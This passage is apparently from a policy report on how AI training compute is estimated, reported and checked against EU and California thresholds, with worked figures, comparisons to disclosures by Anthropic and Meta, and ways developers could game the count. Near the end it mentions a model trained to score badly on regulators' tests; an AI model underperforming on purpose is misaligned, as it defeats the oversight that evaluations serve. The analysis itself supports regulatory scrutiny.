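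The stages are based on the assumption that uncertainty shrinks as training approaches and disappears when it ends. That is true of the developer's own run but not of the purchased data, because the developer learns nothing about the size of the API's model by finishing the run. It would be no surer of its total afterwards, so it should estimate the query compute as soon as it knows how many tokens it will buy.

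The developer also has to watch for changes of plan. Its estimate is only 4 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, enough for about 950 billion more training tokens. If it decided halfway through to train on another 1.5 trillion tokens, the estimate would rise to 1.02 × 10^25. The two weeks would start with that decision, because the developer would then know that its estimate exceeds the threshold.

Erben and colleagues suggest that companies notify the regulator in stages: when they commit their chips, when training ends and when the model is final. The first notice gives the regulator time to prepare, but there is no trained model to assess yet. It would include the method, its assumptions, and the shortest and longest planned training times, which amounts to reporting a range. Developers that update a model continuously have no single moment of commitment, so Erben and colleagues propose counting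 the notification deadline from when the company commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### An itemised entry for the API queries

The Commission asks for one total, in FLOP and to two significant figures, with a description of the method. A total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP looks precise but doesn't show that one part is a guess. Casper and colleagues would require a report with a separate entry for each activity, covering data curation, the main training run, fine-tuning and testing. Each entry would describe the activity and its purpose, justify any exemption or estimate, and show the calculation, cost and compute.

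The version below adds a source for each input and a range for the result, which the Commission seems to want when it asks for documented uncertainties.

| Part of the entry | API queries in the worked case |
|---|---|
| Activity | Buying synthetic training text through another company's closed API |
| Exemptions | None. The data is private, and the developer bought it to improve the model's capabilities |
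| Method | 2 × active parameters × tokens, checked against the payment |
| Inputs | 2 trillion tokens sent, 1 trillion received, 200 billion active parameters |
| Sources | Token counts from the provider's invoices. Active parameters assumed, from published estimates of the total size of closed models and the active share in open ones |
| Uncertainty | 80–500 billion active parameters, giving 4.8 × 10^23 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP (90% range, developer's judgement). Long prompts and rejected guesses from speculative decoding would add to this |
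| Result | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of $21 million |

The entry for the main run would be shorter, since the developer can take the inputs from its own records. Evaluations and pilot experiments would also have entries, each with a result of zero and the reason for the exclusion, so reviewers can see what the developer left out.

Erben and colleagues would reduce the work of preparing such entries by letting a provider certify that its minor techniques together account for less than 20% of the compute, without detailing each one. The developer could have included the API queries in that certification, since they are 12.5% of the total, even though they determine which side of the threshold the model is on. A better rule is to give an item its own entry if a plausible error in it could change the answer. For a model at 10^24 FLOP, a rough figure for the purchased data would be enough.

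### Ranking the inputs as accountants do

Casper and colleagues' comparison with fair value suggests a way to show how solid each input is. IFRS 13, the IFRS Foundation's international accounting standard on fair value, sorts the inputs to a valuation into three levels. It requires companies to rely as much as they can on market evidence and as little as they can on their own assumptions. The worked case's inputs can be ranked this way only by analogy, because the standard covers the valuation of assets and liabilities.

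| Level | Inputs under IFRS 13 | Nearest equivalents in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted prices in an active market for the identical item | Token counts and amounts on the API invoices |
| 2 | Other observable evidence, such as prices of similar items | Market rent of an H100, its peak speed from the data sheet |
| 3 | Unobservable inputs, including the company's own assumptions | Active parameters, serving share, the provider's utilisation |

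Under IFRS 13, a valuation takes the level of its lowest-ranked significant input. The estimate from the payment starts with a Level 1 figure, the $21 million, but the serving share and utilisation bring it down to Level 3. The 15% serving share is Level 3 rather than Level 2, even though it comes from a company's public filing, because the developer is applying a company-wide average to one model, possibly from a different provider. The standard puts an observable figure in Level 3 if it needs a significant adjustment based on unobservable inputs. The estimate from the token count is also Level 3, because of the active parameters. The standard ranks inputs rather than techniques, so neither method is better in principle.

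The total of 9.6 × 10^24 is also Level 3 because the queries are significant to it. They could push the model over the threshold. With a training run of 4 × 10^24, the queries would not be significant, at least in determining whether the model crosses the threshold.

The analogy with IFRS 13 fails for the developer's own records. The standard generally treats a company's own data as unobservable because market participants can't see it. The parameter count and training logs would therefore be in the same category as the guess about the API's model, even though they are the most accurate inputs in the estimate. A compute report should instead distinguish between facts the developer recorded, facts another company recorded, and assumptions.

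Two of the standard's other rules would also work well for compute estimates. A company must give figures for its significant Level 3 inputs, so the developer would have to state its assumption of 200 billion active parameters, not just cite "industry assumptions". When new information changes a valuation method or how it is applied, the company treats the revision as a change of estimate. Under a similar rule, a developer that reported 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could correct the figure without admitting to a false report. If the provider later disclosed that its model has 300 billion active parameters, the total would become 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

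## How estimates have compared with later disclosures

Providers seldom publish the size or training compute of a closed model, so nobody can check most outside estimates. Anthropic supplied a partial check on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many of these models took considerably less, and some had advanced the frontier of AI capability. At almost the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on social media that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

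### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan's statement sets an upper limit for most of the models but gives no figure for any one of them. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable and Mythos. "Most" counts them all equally, so a few of the largest could have taken far more than 10^26. The statement also leaves out models the company has not released. Anthropic's charts mark three of these, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心. The November model is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally.

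The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish clarified this on social media. It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which 机器之心 lists among the continuing demands on Anthropic's chips. If it doesn't, the model's total would be higher under the European rules.

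Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss (the prediction error after the main training run) of 0.279, which suggests that Anthropic did one main run and kept training the resulting model. California's law counts the original run as well as later changes, so the compute figure for a later release depends on whether Anthropic included compute from earlier training.

The disclosure concerns 10^26 FLOPs, and a model could be well below that and still exceed the European threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has supported since June, to bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. This implies that some Claude models lie between 10^25 and 10^26. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though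 he cannot see their data. If he is right, outsiders may have overestimated Claude's compute by more than that of other companies' models, and cutting the estimates for OpenAI or Google by the same factor would be unjustified.

### How one estimate came out four times too high

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of leading models on LessWrong, had guessed that the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, he worked out which of his inputs could have been wrong. He thinks the disclosure probably applies to Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly to Opus 5, and that Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 could still be above 10^26 FLOP.

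| Input | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing capacity used for training | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |

Nesov assumes that a developer picks the amount of training data in proportion to the size of its model. If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, the architecture formula becomes

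C ≈ 6 × r × P²

His earlier inputs give 6 × 120 × (650 billion)², or 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the revised ones give 7.3 × 10^25. The estimate grows with the square of the parameter count, because a larger model needs more computation per token and is also trained on more tokens. A 31% cut in parameters therefore lowers the estimate by 52%, and halving the tokens per parameter halves what remains. Either change alone would have left the estimate at about 1.5 × 10^26, still above the ceiling Anthropic gave.

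The hardware method gives nearly the same two answers. Assuming a three-month run at 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 25,000 working with 16-bit numbers perform 7.7 × 10^25. The number of chips and the number format each account for a factor of two in the error. The two methods agreed just as closely when both were wrong, because Nesov had inferred the model's size from the compute he thought Anthropic had.

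Nesov also compared the cost of running the model with reports of Anthropic's gross margin, but this seemingly independent check could not have shown him that his estimate of the model's size was too high. The cost depends on both the model's active parameters and the utilisation of the chips that serve it, and the chip time needed to read an input token is proportional to the first divided by the second. A model with 650 billion active parameters at 60% utilisation needs almost the same chip time as one with 450 billion at 40%, or one with 325 billion at 30%, and the reported margin was consistent with all three.

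Nesov chose the new inputs to fit the disclosure, so his revision gives a possible explanation for the error but can't establish that it is the right one. He considered attributing the whole error to the parameter count, which would have meant a model half the size. Matching the reported margins would then have required assuming about 30% utilisation, so he spread the correction over several inputs instead. Anthropic has not confirmed any of these inputs.

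The correction also changed Nesov's forecasts. He had expected the first leading models of 2027 to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit numbers. He now guesses that the large run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, again a quarter of the earlier figure.

His revised size for the Opus models would also change a customer's estimate. If the API in the worked case ran a model with 450 billion active parameters, generating the purchased data would have taken 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the developer's total to 1.11 × 10^25. With the earlier guess of 650 billion, the total would be 1.23 × 10^25. Both totals are over the European threshold, so the developer would have reached the right conclusion even with a size that was 44% too high.

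### Earlier corrections to Claude estimates

Anthropic had corrected outsiders' claims downward twice before. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that in January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Rumours had put the cost in the billions. Amodei also denied that a larger, unreleased model had produced synthetic data for Sonnet, so any estimate that included compute for generating that data would have been too high.

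Even a dollar figure this vague limits the possible number of operations. If "a few" means $20–50 million, and an H100 costs $2–3 an hour and runs at 35% of its 16-bit peak, the money buys between 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost $160–240 million, and a billion dollars would have bought at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

A month later Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet should not be considered a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів* reported the correction and the company's warning that future models would be much bigger.

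All three corrections lowered the public figure, but they are a poor sample of outside estimates. Companies benefit from looking efficient and have less reason to disclose that they used more compute than people thought, especially when a higher figure could subject them to legal requirements. Outsiders may have underestimated the compute used for other models without ever finding out.

### Checking the methods on Meta's models

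Meta publishes the size, training tokens and chip-hours of its Llama models, so anyone can apply the architecture and hardware methods to the same model. The table's inputs come from Meta's model cards and its Llama 3 paper. Dividing the architecture estimate by the maximum compute that the reported H100-hours could have delivered with 16-bit numbers gives the utilisation at which the two methods would agree.

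| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × P × D | H100-hours | Implied utilisation | Hardware estimate at 50%, compared with 6 × P × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 370,000 | 5% | 10 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 460,000 | 11% | 4.7 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 14% | 3.6 times |
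| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 25% | 2.0 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 35% | 1.4 times |

The largest model is the best documented. Meta reported that its chips achieved 38–43% of their peak during training and that more than 90% of the time went into useful work, which together give an overall utilization of roughly 34–39%. The implied 35% falls within that range. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and guessed 50% utilization would have estimated 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 45% too high and outside the Commission's 30% tolerance.

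The error is larger for smaller models. When training a small model, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, and a company has less reason to tune software for a run that costs under a million dollars. The hours may also include work that the token count leaves out.

Llama 3.2 1B is almost certainly the language model that the Commission calls Model H. The Commission does not name its examples, but both models have 1 billion parameters and used 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission's figure of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP is ten times the architecture estimate.

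The gap most likely arose because the chips ran at about a twentieth of their capacity rather than half. Meta trained the small model partly on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but this distillation doesn't fit the figures as an explanation. Running 9 trillion tokens through both teachers would have taken 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than 370,000 H100-hours could deliver at full speed. Meta also lists the teachers' work separately, at 86,000 hours for its small models together.

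The difference changes how the Commission would classify Model H, because 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP is well above its 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model and 6.6 × 10^22 is below it. However, Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down the 8B model, and the 1B model would be above the threshold again if the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the 8B model counts.

Llama 3.1 70B is the closest match to the developer's model in the worked case. If the developer's chips only matched the utilisation of Meta's, training on 20 trillion tokens would take 9.3 million H100-hours instead of 6.7 million, and at $2.50 an hour would cost $23 million instead of $17 million. The compute would still be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But a regulator who knew only the 9.3 million hours and assumed 35% utilisation would estimate 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the model exceeded the European threshold before counting any purchased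 data.

### Test scores and training loss

Anthropic's charts also show how the third method, which infers compute from test scores, can go wrong. They give each model's pretraining loss and its score on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of a capability index that combines many tests. The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. An outsider who attributed the rise to larger main runs would have been wrong, since the loss hardly changed.

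OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), which suggests that its main training run was larger or more efficient. But o3 scored higher on the AECI (149 against 137), so a curve of score against compute would give o3 the higher compute estimate. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. Reinforcement learning could account for much of o3's lead, and o3 may have used more compute in total, but the scores are not enough to determine this.

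The relation between loss and capability also shifts over time. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, with no matching acceleration in capability scores. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and that the AECI scores come from different test settings, so small differences between the companies mean little.

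### GPT-4 and the chief executive's figure

OpenAI has never published the cost of GPT-4. At an MIT event in April 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said training the model had cost more than $100 million when someone asked whether it had cost that much. Cottier and colleagues later estimated the amortised hardware and energy cost at $40 million, which looks like a serious underestimate.

Most of the difference between the $40 million estimate and Altman's "more than $100 million" could come from which costs each includes. Renting the chips would have cost about $80 million if GPT-4 followed the average ratio between rental and amortised estimates. Multiplying the $40 million by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median allowance for experiments and failed runs, gives $88 million. If staff accounted for 29–49% of the project's cost, the total comes to about $125–170 million. Altman did not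 specify which costs he meant, and only the total including staff is clearly above $100 million. However, the 90% range for the $40 million estimate extends to four times that amount, so his remark would not refute it even if he meant the final run alone.

The compute estimate for GPT-4 has even less support. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the main run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on roughly 24,000 A100 chips. Those chips had a combined peak of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the run would have lasted about three months at 35% utilisation. The figures are plausible together, and at an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour they give a rental cost of about $80 million. But cost and compute estimates for GPT-4 seem to rest on the same unconfirmed reports about its hardware. Altman's remark can't confirm those reports, because many combinations of chips, time and staff could cost $100 million.

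His answer has since been repeated without the "more than". 24 Канал reports, without a source, that OpenAI spent about $100 million on GPT-4. An estimator who took that as the cost of the final run would get more than twice Cottier and colleagues' figure, and converting it to operations would double the compute estimate as well.

### Who can rely on which estimate

| Estimator and method | What tested it | Error found |
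|---|---|---|
| Developer, from its own parameter and token counts | A detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B | About 6% too low |
| Outsider, from published chip-hours at 50% utilisation | Meta's parameter and token counts | 1.4 to 10 times too high |
| Outsider, from guesses about chips and model size | Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP | At least 3 times too high for Opus, if the ceiling applies to it |
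| Outsider, using the final run's amortised cost for the whole project | Altman's remark about GPT-4 | At least 2.5 times too low |
| API customer, from a closed model's answers to rare-fact questions | Open models of known size | Within 3.2 times either way for 90% of models, for total parameters only |

Estimates based on counts of active parameters and tokens have matched later disclosures most closely, and a regulator can calculate most of a training run's compute from those two numbers alone. Chip-hours are also accurate, but they are of little use without the utilisation the developer measured on that run. A general utilisation figure such as 50%, or even the usual range of 30–50%, would have been too high for four of the five Llama models.

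That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's "Confident" label, which allows a guessed utilisation. If utilisation were assumed to be 50%, the estimates for the three smallest Llama models would all fall outside the label's threefold margin. Nesov's first figure for Opus would have fallen outside the "Confident" interval but inside the "Likely" one.

An outsider judging an undisclosed model should therefore allow for an error of at least a factor of four, and more if the estimate depends on several guesses that nobody has checked against a published model. An error that large makes estimates near a threshold inconclusive. An estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could not establish that Opus was over California's threshold, but an estimate of 10^24 would have been fairly good evidence that a model was under it.

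API customers have not been able to check their estimates in the same way, because the Anthropic disclosure concerns training compute and no provider of a leading closed model has published its active parameters. The worked case's figure of 200 billion is therefore as uncertain as it was before December 2026. Margin estimates have been tested once, when Anthropic's October filing suggested that PitchBook had overestimated the company's serving cost by a factor of nearly four, about the same factor by which Nesov's estimate for Opus was off.

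## How estimates can be gamed, and the checks against it

An honest outsider can misjudge a model's compute by a factor of four, so a developer that wants a low figure has wide latitude to produce one. It can choose the lowest defensible value for every unknown input. It can also arrange its work so that some of the compute isn't counted, which is harder to challenge because the reported figure may be correct under the rules.

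### Choosing favourable inputs

Suppose the developer in the worked case has good reason to think that the API provider spends 25% of its revenue on serving customers, not the 15% assumed earlier. The estimate from the payment rises to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. Changing any one input would bring the total back under it.

| Choice | Total, in FLOP | What answers it |
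|---|---|---|
| Assume a provider margin of 85% instead of 75% | 9.7 × 10^24 | Evidence from the same provider and period |
| Assume the provider's chips run at 20% of peak instead of 30% | 9.9 × 10^24 | Measurements from comparable services |
| Use the on-demand chip price of $4.50 an hour instead of $2.50 | 9.6 × 10^24 | The price large customers pay, on the date of the queries |
| Start from a bill with a 50% partner discount | 9.5 × 10^24 | The list price before discounts |
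| Switch to the token count and guess 200 billion active parameters | 9.6 × 10^24 | Both methods reported, with the gap explained |

Each choice of input is defensible on its own, so a reviewer who looks at one input at a time will find nothing wrong. The warning sign is that every doubtful choice lowers the total. A regulator could remove much of the developer's freedom to choose inputs by publishing default values for the serving share, chip price and utilisation, and asking developers to justify using any others. The defaults would be wrong for many providers, but a developer could not choose whether the error raised or lowered its estimate.

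Understating utilisation on the developer's own run is much easier to catch. If the developer reported its 6.7 million H100-hours at 25% utilisation instead of 35%, the hardware method would give 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the parameter and token counts would still give 8.4 × 10^24.

Internal prices matter mainly when a rule measures cost in dollars. A developer that owns its chips could report $10 million for a training run that would cost $17 million on rented chips. Valuing compute at market prices, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, removes this advantage.

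Developers can also use the Commission's 30% tolerance to underreport. Read literally, it lets a developer that believes its true total is 1.25 × 10^25 report 9.7 × 10^24, because the true total is less than 30% above the reported one. The model would still be over the threshold, and the developer's working papers could show that it knew this.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate. The geometric mean of the two would decide whether a model crosses the threshold, so developers could not pick the lower one. For example, if the estimates were 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25, the mean would be 1.1 × 10^25.

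### Moving work outside the count

Casper and colleagues are most concerned about what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a large teacher, trains a second model on the teacher's outputs, and reports only the compute for the second. Suppose the developer in the worked case had trained its own teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and generated the same synthetic data with it. The total for the second model would still be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rules, which exclude the training of parent models. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute the developer used to produce the final system, including the teacher's training, for a total of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

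DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, but its $6 million cost excludes R1's training. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's own base model, so V3 must have learned from an earlier version of R1.

Their wording covers compute that the developer "expends", which seems to include the compute for training its own teacher but not for training a teacher it only queried. On that reading, the worked case has the same total under both sets of rules, since the developer bought its data. But a developer could then get around the rule by having another company train the teacher and buying its outputs.

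The European Commission can partly address a hidden teacher in two ways. First, it treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service. An in-house teacher arguably fits that description, in which case the company would have to meet the Act's duties for the teacher itself. Second, the Commission can use the distilled model's capabilities to designate it as one with systemic risk.

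A developer can also lower its total by publishing resources it uses in training. If the developer in the worked case put its synthetic data online, its European total would apparently fall from 9.6 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not specify how long before training the data must be available. Publishing a base model would not lower the total in Europe, because the Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a developer starts from. It would lower the total under the principles of Casper and colleagues, who exempt open resources. They therefore suggest still counting anything the developer itself released shortly before development began, for example within six months.

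A developer can also divide the work between companies. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and a second company uses 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train it further. The second company normally does not become the provider of a new model, because it used less than a third of the original compute. The combined total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

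The Commission would add the two companies' figures together if the second worked on behalf of the first. When a consortium has a model developed, the Commission usually treats its coordinator as the provider, but decides case by case. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. That definition would not cover companies with an unwritten understanding, so a regulator would need evidence such as shared staff, payments or exclusive access to the model.

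A developer could exploit a broad exemption for safety work by labeling ordinary fine-tuning as safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as it does not also make the model more capable. To prevent mislabeling, they would require a justification that an auditor can check.

### What the remedies cost

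Counting all upstream compute can bring small models under rules meant for large ones. If a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and distils ten small models from it, the teacher's compute counts toward each of the ten, and all of them exceed the threshold, even one that runs on a phone. Casper and colleagues note that regulators may want to target developers or families of models instead of single models, but leave the details to others. The developer would also have to trace the origins of each dataset and set of weights, which is hard for a company that has reused material for years.

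The six-month exception would put a developer that publishes its data or weights at a disadvantage, because it would have to keep counting them while a competitor that downloads them would not. A developer could wait until the six months have passed, but it would then be training on older material.

If partners count as one developer, someone has to add up their compute. Each partner may then have to tell the others its model sizes and chip counts, which companies guard closely. An itemised report carries a similar risk because it puts a description of the developer's methods in a regulator's files. Casper and colleagues list regulatory burden and information security among the drawbacks of their proposals. The Commission has to protect the trade secrets it receives, but a theft from its files could expose several companies at once.

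Counting safety training toward a model's compute total penalizes developers for doing it, though usually only slightly. The Commission excludes only purely diagnostic work, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts. Erben and colleagues estimate that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 1% of the compute of its main run. At that rate, all such fine-tuning would add less than 10^23 FLOP to the worked case. An exemption might therefore reduce an honest developer's total very little, while letting a dishonest one hide larger amounts of other compute by labeling it as safety training.

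No list of counting rules will stay complete. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition creates an incentive to design models that comply technically but defeat the purpose of the count. Casper and colleagues propose that regulators update thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year. Such frequent updates would be hard on developers, because a training method chosen under one definition may count differently by the time the model is ready.

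### A second threshold in money

Casper and colleagues also propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules, because a developer can lower one without lowering the other. We assume a cost threshold of about $20 million, which is what 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s costs at the worked case's prices.

| How the developer gets its extra data | Total compute, in FLOP | Total cost |
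|---|---|---|
| Buys it through the closed API | 9.6 × 10^24 | $38 million |
| Pays people $21 million to write it | 8.4 × 10^24 | $38 million |
| Generates it on rented chips with a free open model of 200 billion active parameters | 9.6 × 10^24 | About $20 million |

The first developer could argue for months about the size of the API's model, but the developer's bill would put it over the cost threshold straight away. Casper and colleagues say that, for purchased queries in general, the compute may be uncertain but the cost is "unambiguous and auditable". The drawback, shown in the second row, is that a developer whose extra data took no compute would face the same duties.

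Erben and colleagues see "little upside" in replacing a compute threshold with a cost threshold. A cost threshold would need more frequent adjustment, they point out, because the price of a given amount of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and there is no agreement on whether to include staff and experiments. They also cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about $7 million, roughly a third of the figure above, so the threshold depends heavily on the prices used. These objections are weaker against a cost threshold that is added to the compute threshold mainly to catch what it misses.

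How a law combines its tests also affects how easily developers can avoid it. SB 1047's main test covered a model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so a developer could escape by getting under either number. If exceeding one had been enough, the developer would have had to get under both. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, a developer that met the company-wide test could still avoid the rules by keeping each model's reported compute low.

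### Documented and conceivable cases

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public evidence that any developer has changed its accounting or its training since 2025 to stay under a compute threshold. Cohere, itself a model developer, warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* in 2024 that thresholds could give developers an incentive to game them, but it named no cases.

Several known episodes look like gaming but are something else. Microsoft asked the Commission to drop the rule on synthetic data, but this was lobbying for a different rule. DeepSeek's $6 million figure misled many readers, but no threshold depended on it. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which could suggest that it was avoiding California's threshold, but the company has publicly supported a threshold ten times lower.

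The closest documented behaviour to gaming an estimate is hiding purchases from the seller. Anthropic reported developers using fraudulent accounts and resold transcripts, apparently to get training data that it would not have sold them. The same methods would also leave a regulator with no invoices in the developer's name.

The lack of cases is weak evidence of good behaviour, because regulators have had little chance to find any. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that neither the European rules nor the American order of 2023 set up an independent way to verify reported compute, or to check whether a developer had used distillation or split training to avoid a threshold.

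A developer can lawfully train a model with less compute to stay under a threshold. The developer in the worked case could train on 19 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion and use 4.2 × 10^23 fewer FLOP, about doubling its distance from the threshold. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards methods that use less compute, and worry that this could discourage promising techniques that need more.

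A limit on only one stage of training could also lead developers to move work to another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves by limits on pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December 2026 that developers could manipulate this measure and that limiting pretraining might make them rely more on reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). A cumulative compute count is less exposed to this shift because it covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

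### Checking a figure without trusting the developer

A regulator can start by comparing the developer's two estimates. Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both methods were available. They regard a factor of two as normal and a factor of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance, so a developer could understate its compute and still stay below ten. For example, a developer that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and understated its tokens to get an estimate of 9 × 10^24 would show a gap of only 4.4. The geometric mean of the two estimates would be 1.9 × 10^25, which is still above a 10^25 threshold.

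The comparison works only if the utilisation figure comes from the chips' own counters and not from the developer's token count. A regulator could also run a check that doesn't need utilisation. No H100 can exceed its peak speed, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 million in 8-bit. A developer with fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours in total cannot have reached the threshold on its own chips.

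The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use. If that figure comes from a meter, the regulator can also divide it by the power each chip draws and compare the result with the chip-hours in the logs. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures with each other would not detect fraudulent reporting. It does make fraud harder, because the developer has to falsify every record consistently.

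Cloud companies hold records that the developer does not control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing data and basic technical data on chip use can probably show whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it used, without access to the customer's code or data. The method is weaker when the developer owns the cloud company or has close ties to it. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that the Commission's legal authority over cloud records is unclear. They suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance.

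A developer could also spread one run across several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring. Splitting a run has become easier because newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer. The groups that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet needed to exchange results only once every 38 minutes. The cloud companies could probably detect a split run only by sharing information with each other. Splitting a run does not change the number of operations that count under the law, so it helps only a developer that is also willing to hide the run.

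Tracking large clusters identifies companies that could have trained a model above the threshold. The American order of 2023 required reports on clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A cluster of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days at 35% utilisation. The worked case used 10,000 chips, so the order would not have required a report on its cluster, even though the run nearly reaches the European threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests monitoring smaller clusters if developers learn to train dangerous models across them, and concedes that this would be more intrusive.

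Test scores can reveal models that perform better than their declared compute would suggest, and Erben and colleagues propose investigating these outliers. But honest developers can also produce outliers through better algorithms, distillation or reasoning training, and Epoch AI expects reasoning training to weaken the link between compute and capability further as its share of total compute grows. An outlier is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not enough by itself to justify a penalty. A developer could also avoid detection by training its model to do badly on the tests a regulator uses.

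Employees may know things that none of these records show. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches, and Erben and colleagues propose extending protected reporting channels to staff at cloud companies as well as AI developers. An engineer who knows that a team deleted its token logs could reveal the fraud even if the developer's documents are all consistent with each other.

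### Checks on purchased queries

Most of these checks were designed for training runs, and the chips that answered the developer's queries belong to someone else.

| Check | Developer's own training run | Queries bought through a closed API |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and architecture estimates | Good, if the records are independent | No, but the token count and payment can be compared |
| Cloud usage records | Good for rented chips | No |
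| Cluster tracking | Shows capacity only | No |
| Test-score outliers | Weak | Weak, but may reveal undeclared distillation |
| Whistleblowers | Good | Good |
| Developer's invoices | Useful for rented chips | Good for tokens and payment, not for model size |

The proposal by Heim and colleagues leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, though they say their methods could help if governments wanted to regulate them. A regulator with the provider's cloud records would see one pool of chips serving all customers, and only the provider's own logs can show each customer's share. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to the compute used to run models. The European rules count some of that compute when it produces training data, but they put the duty on the company that trains on the data, so the seller does not have to report it.

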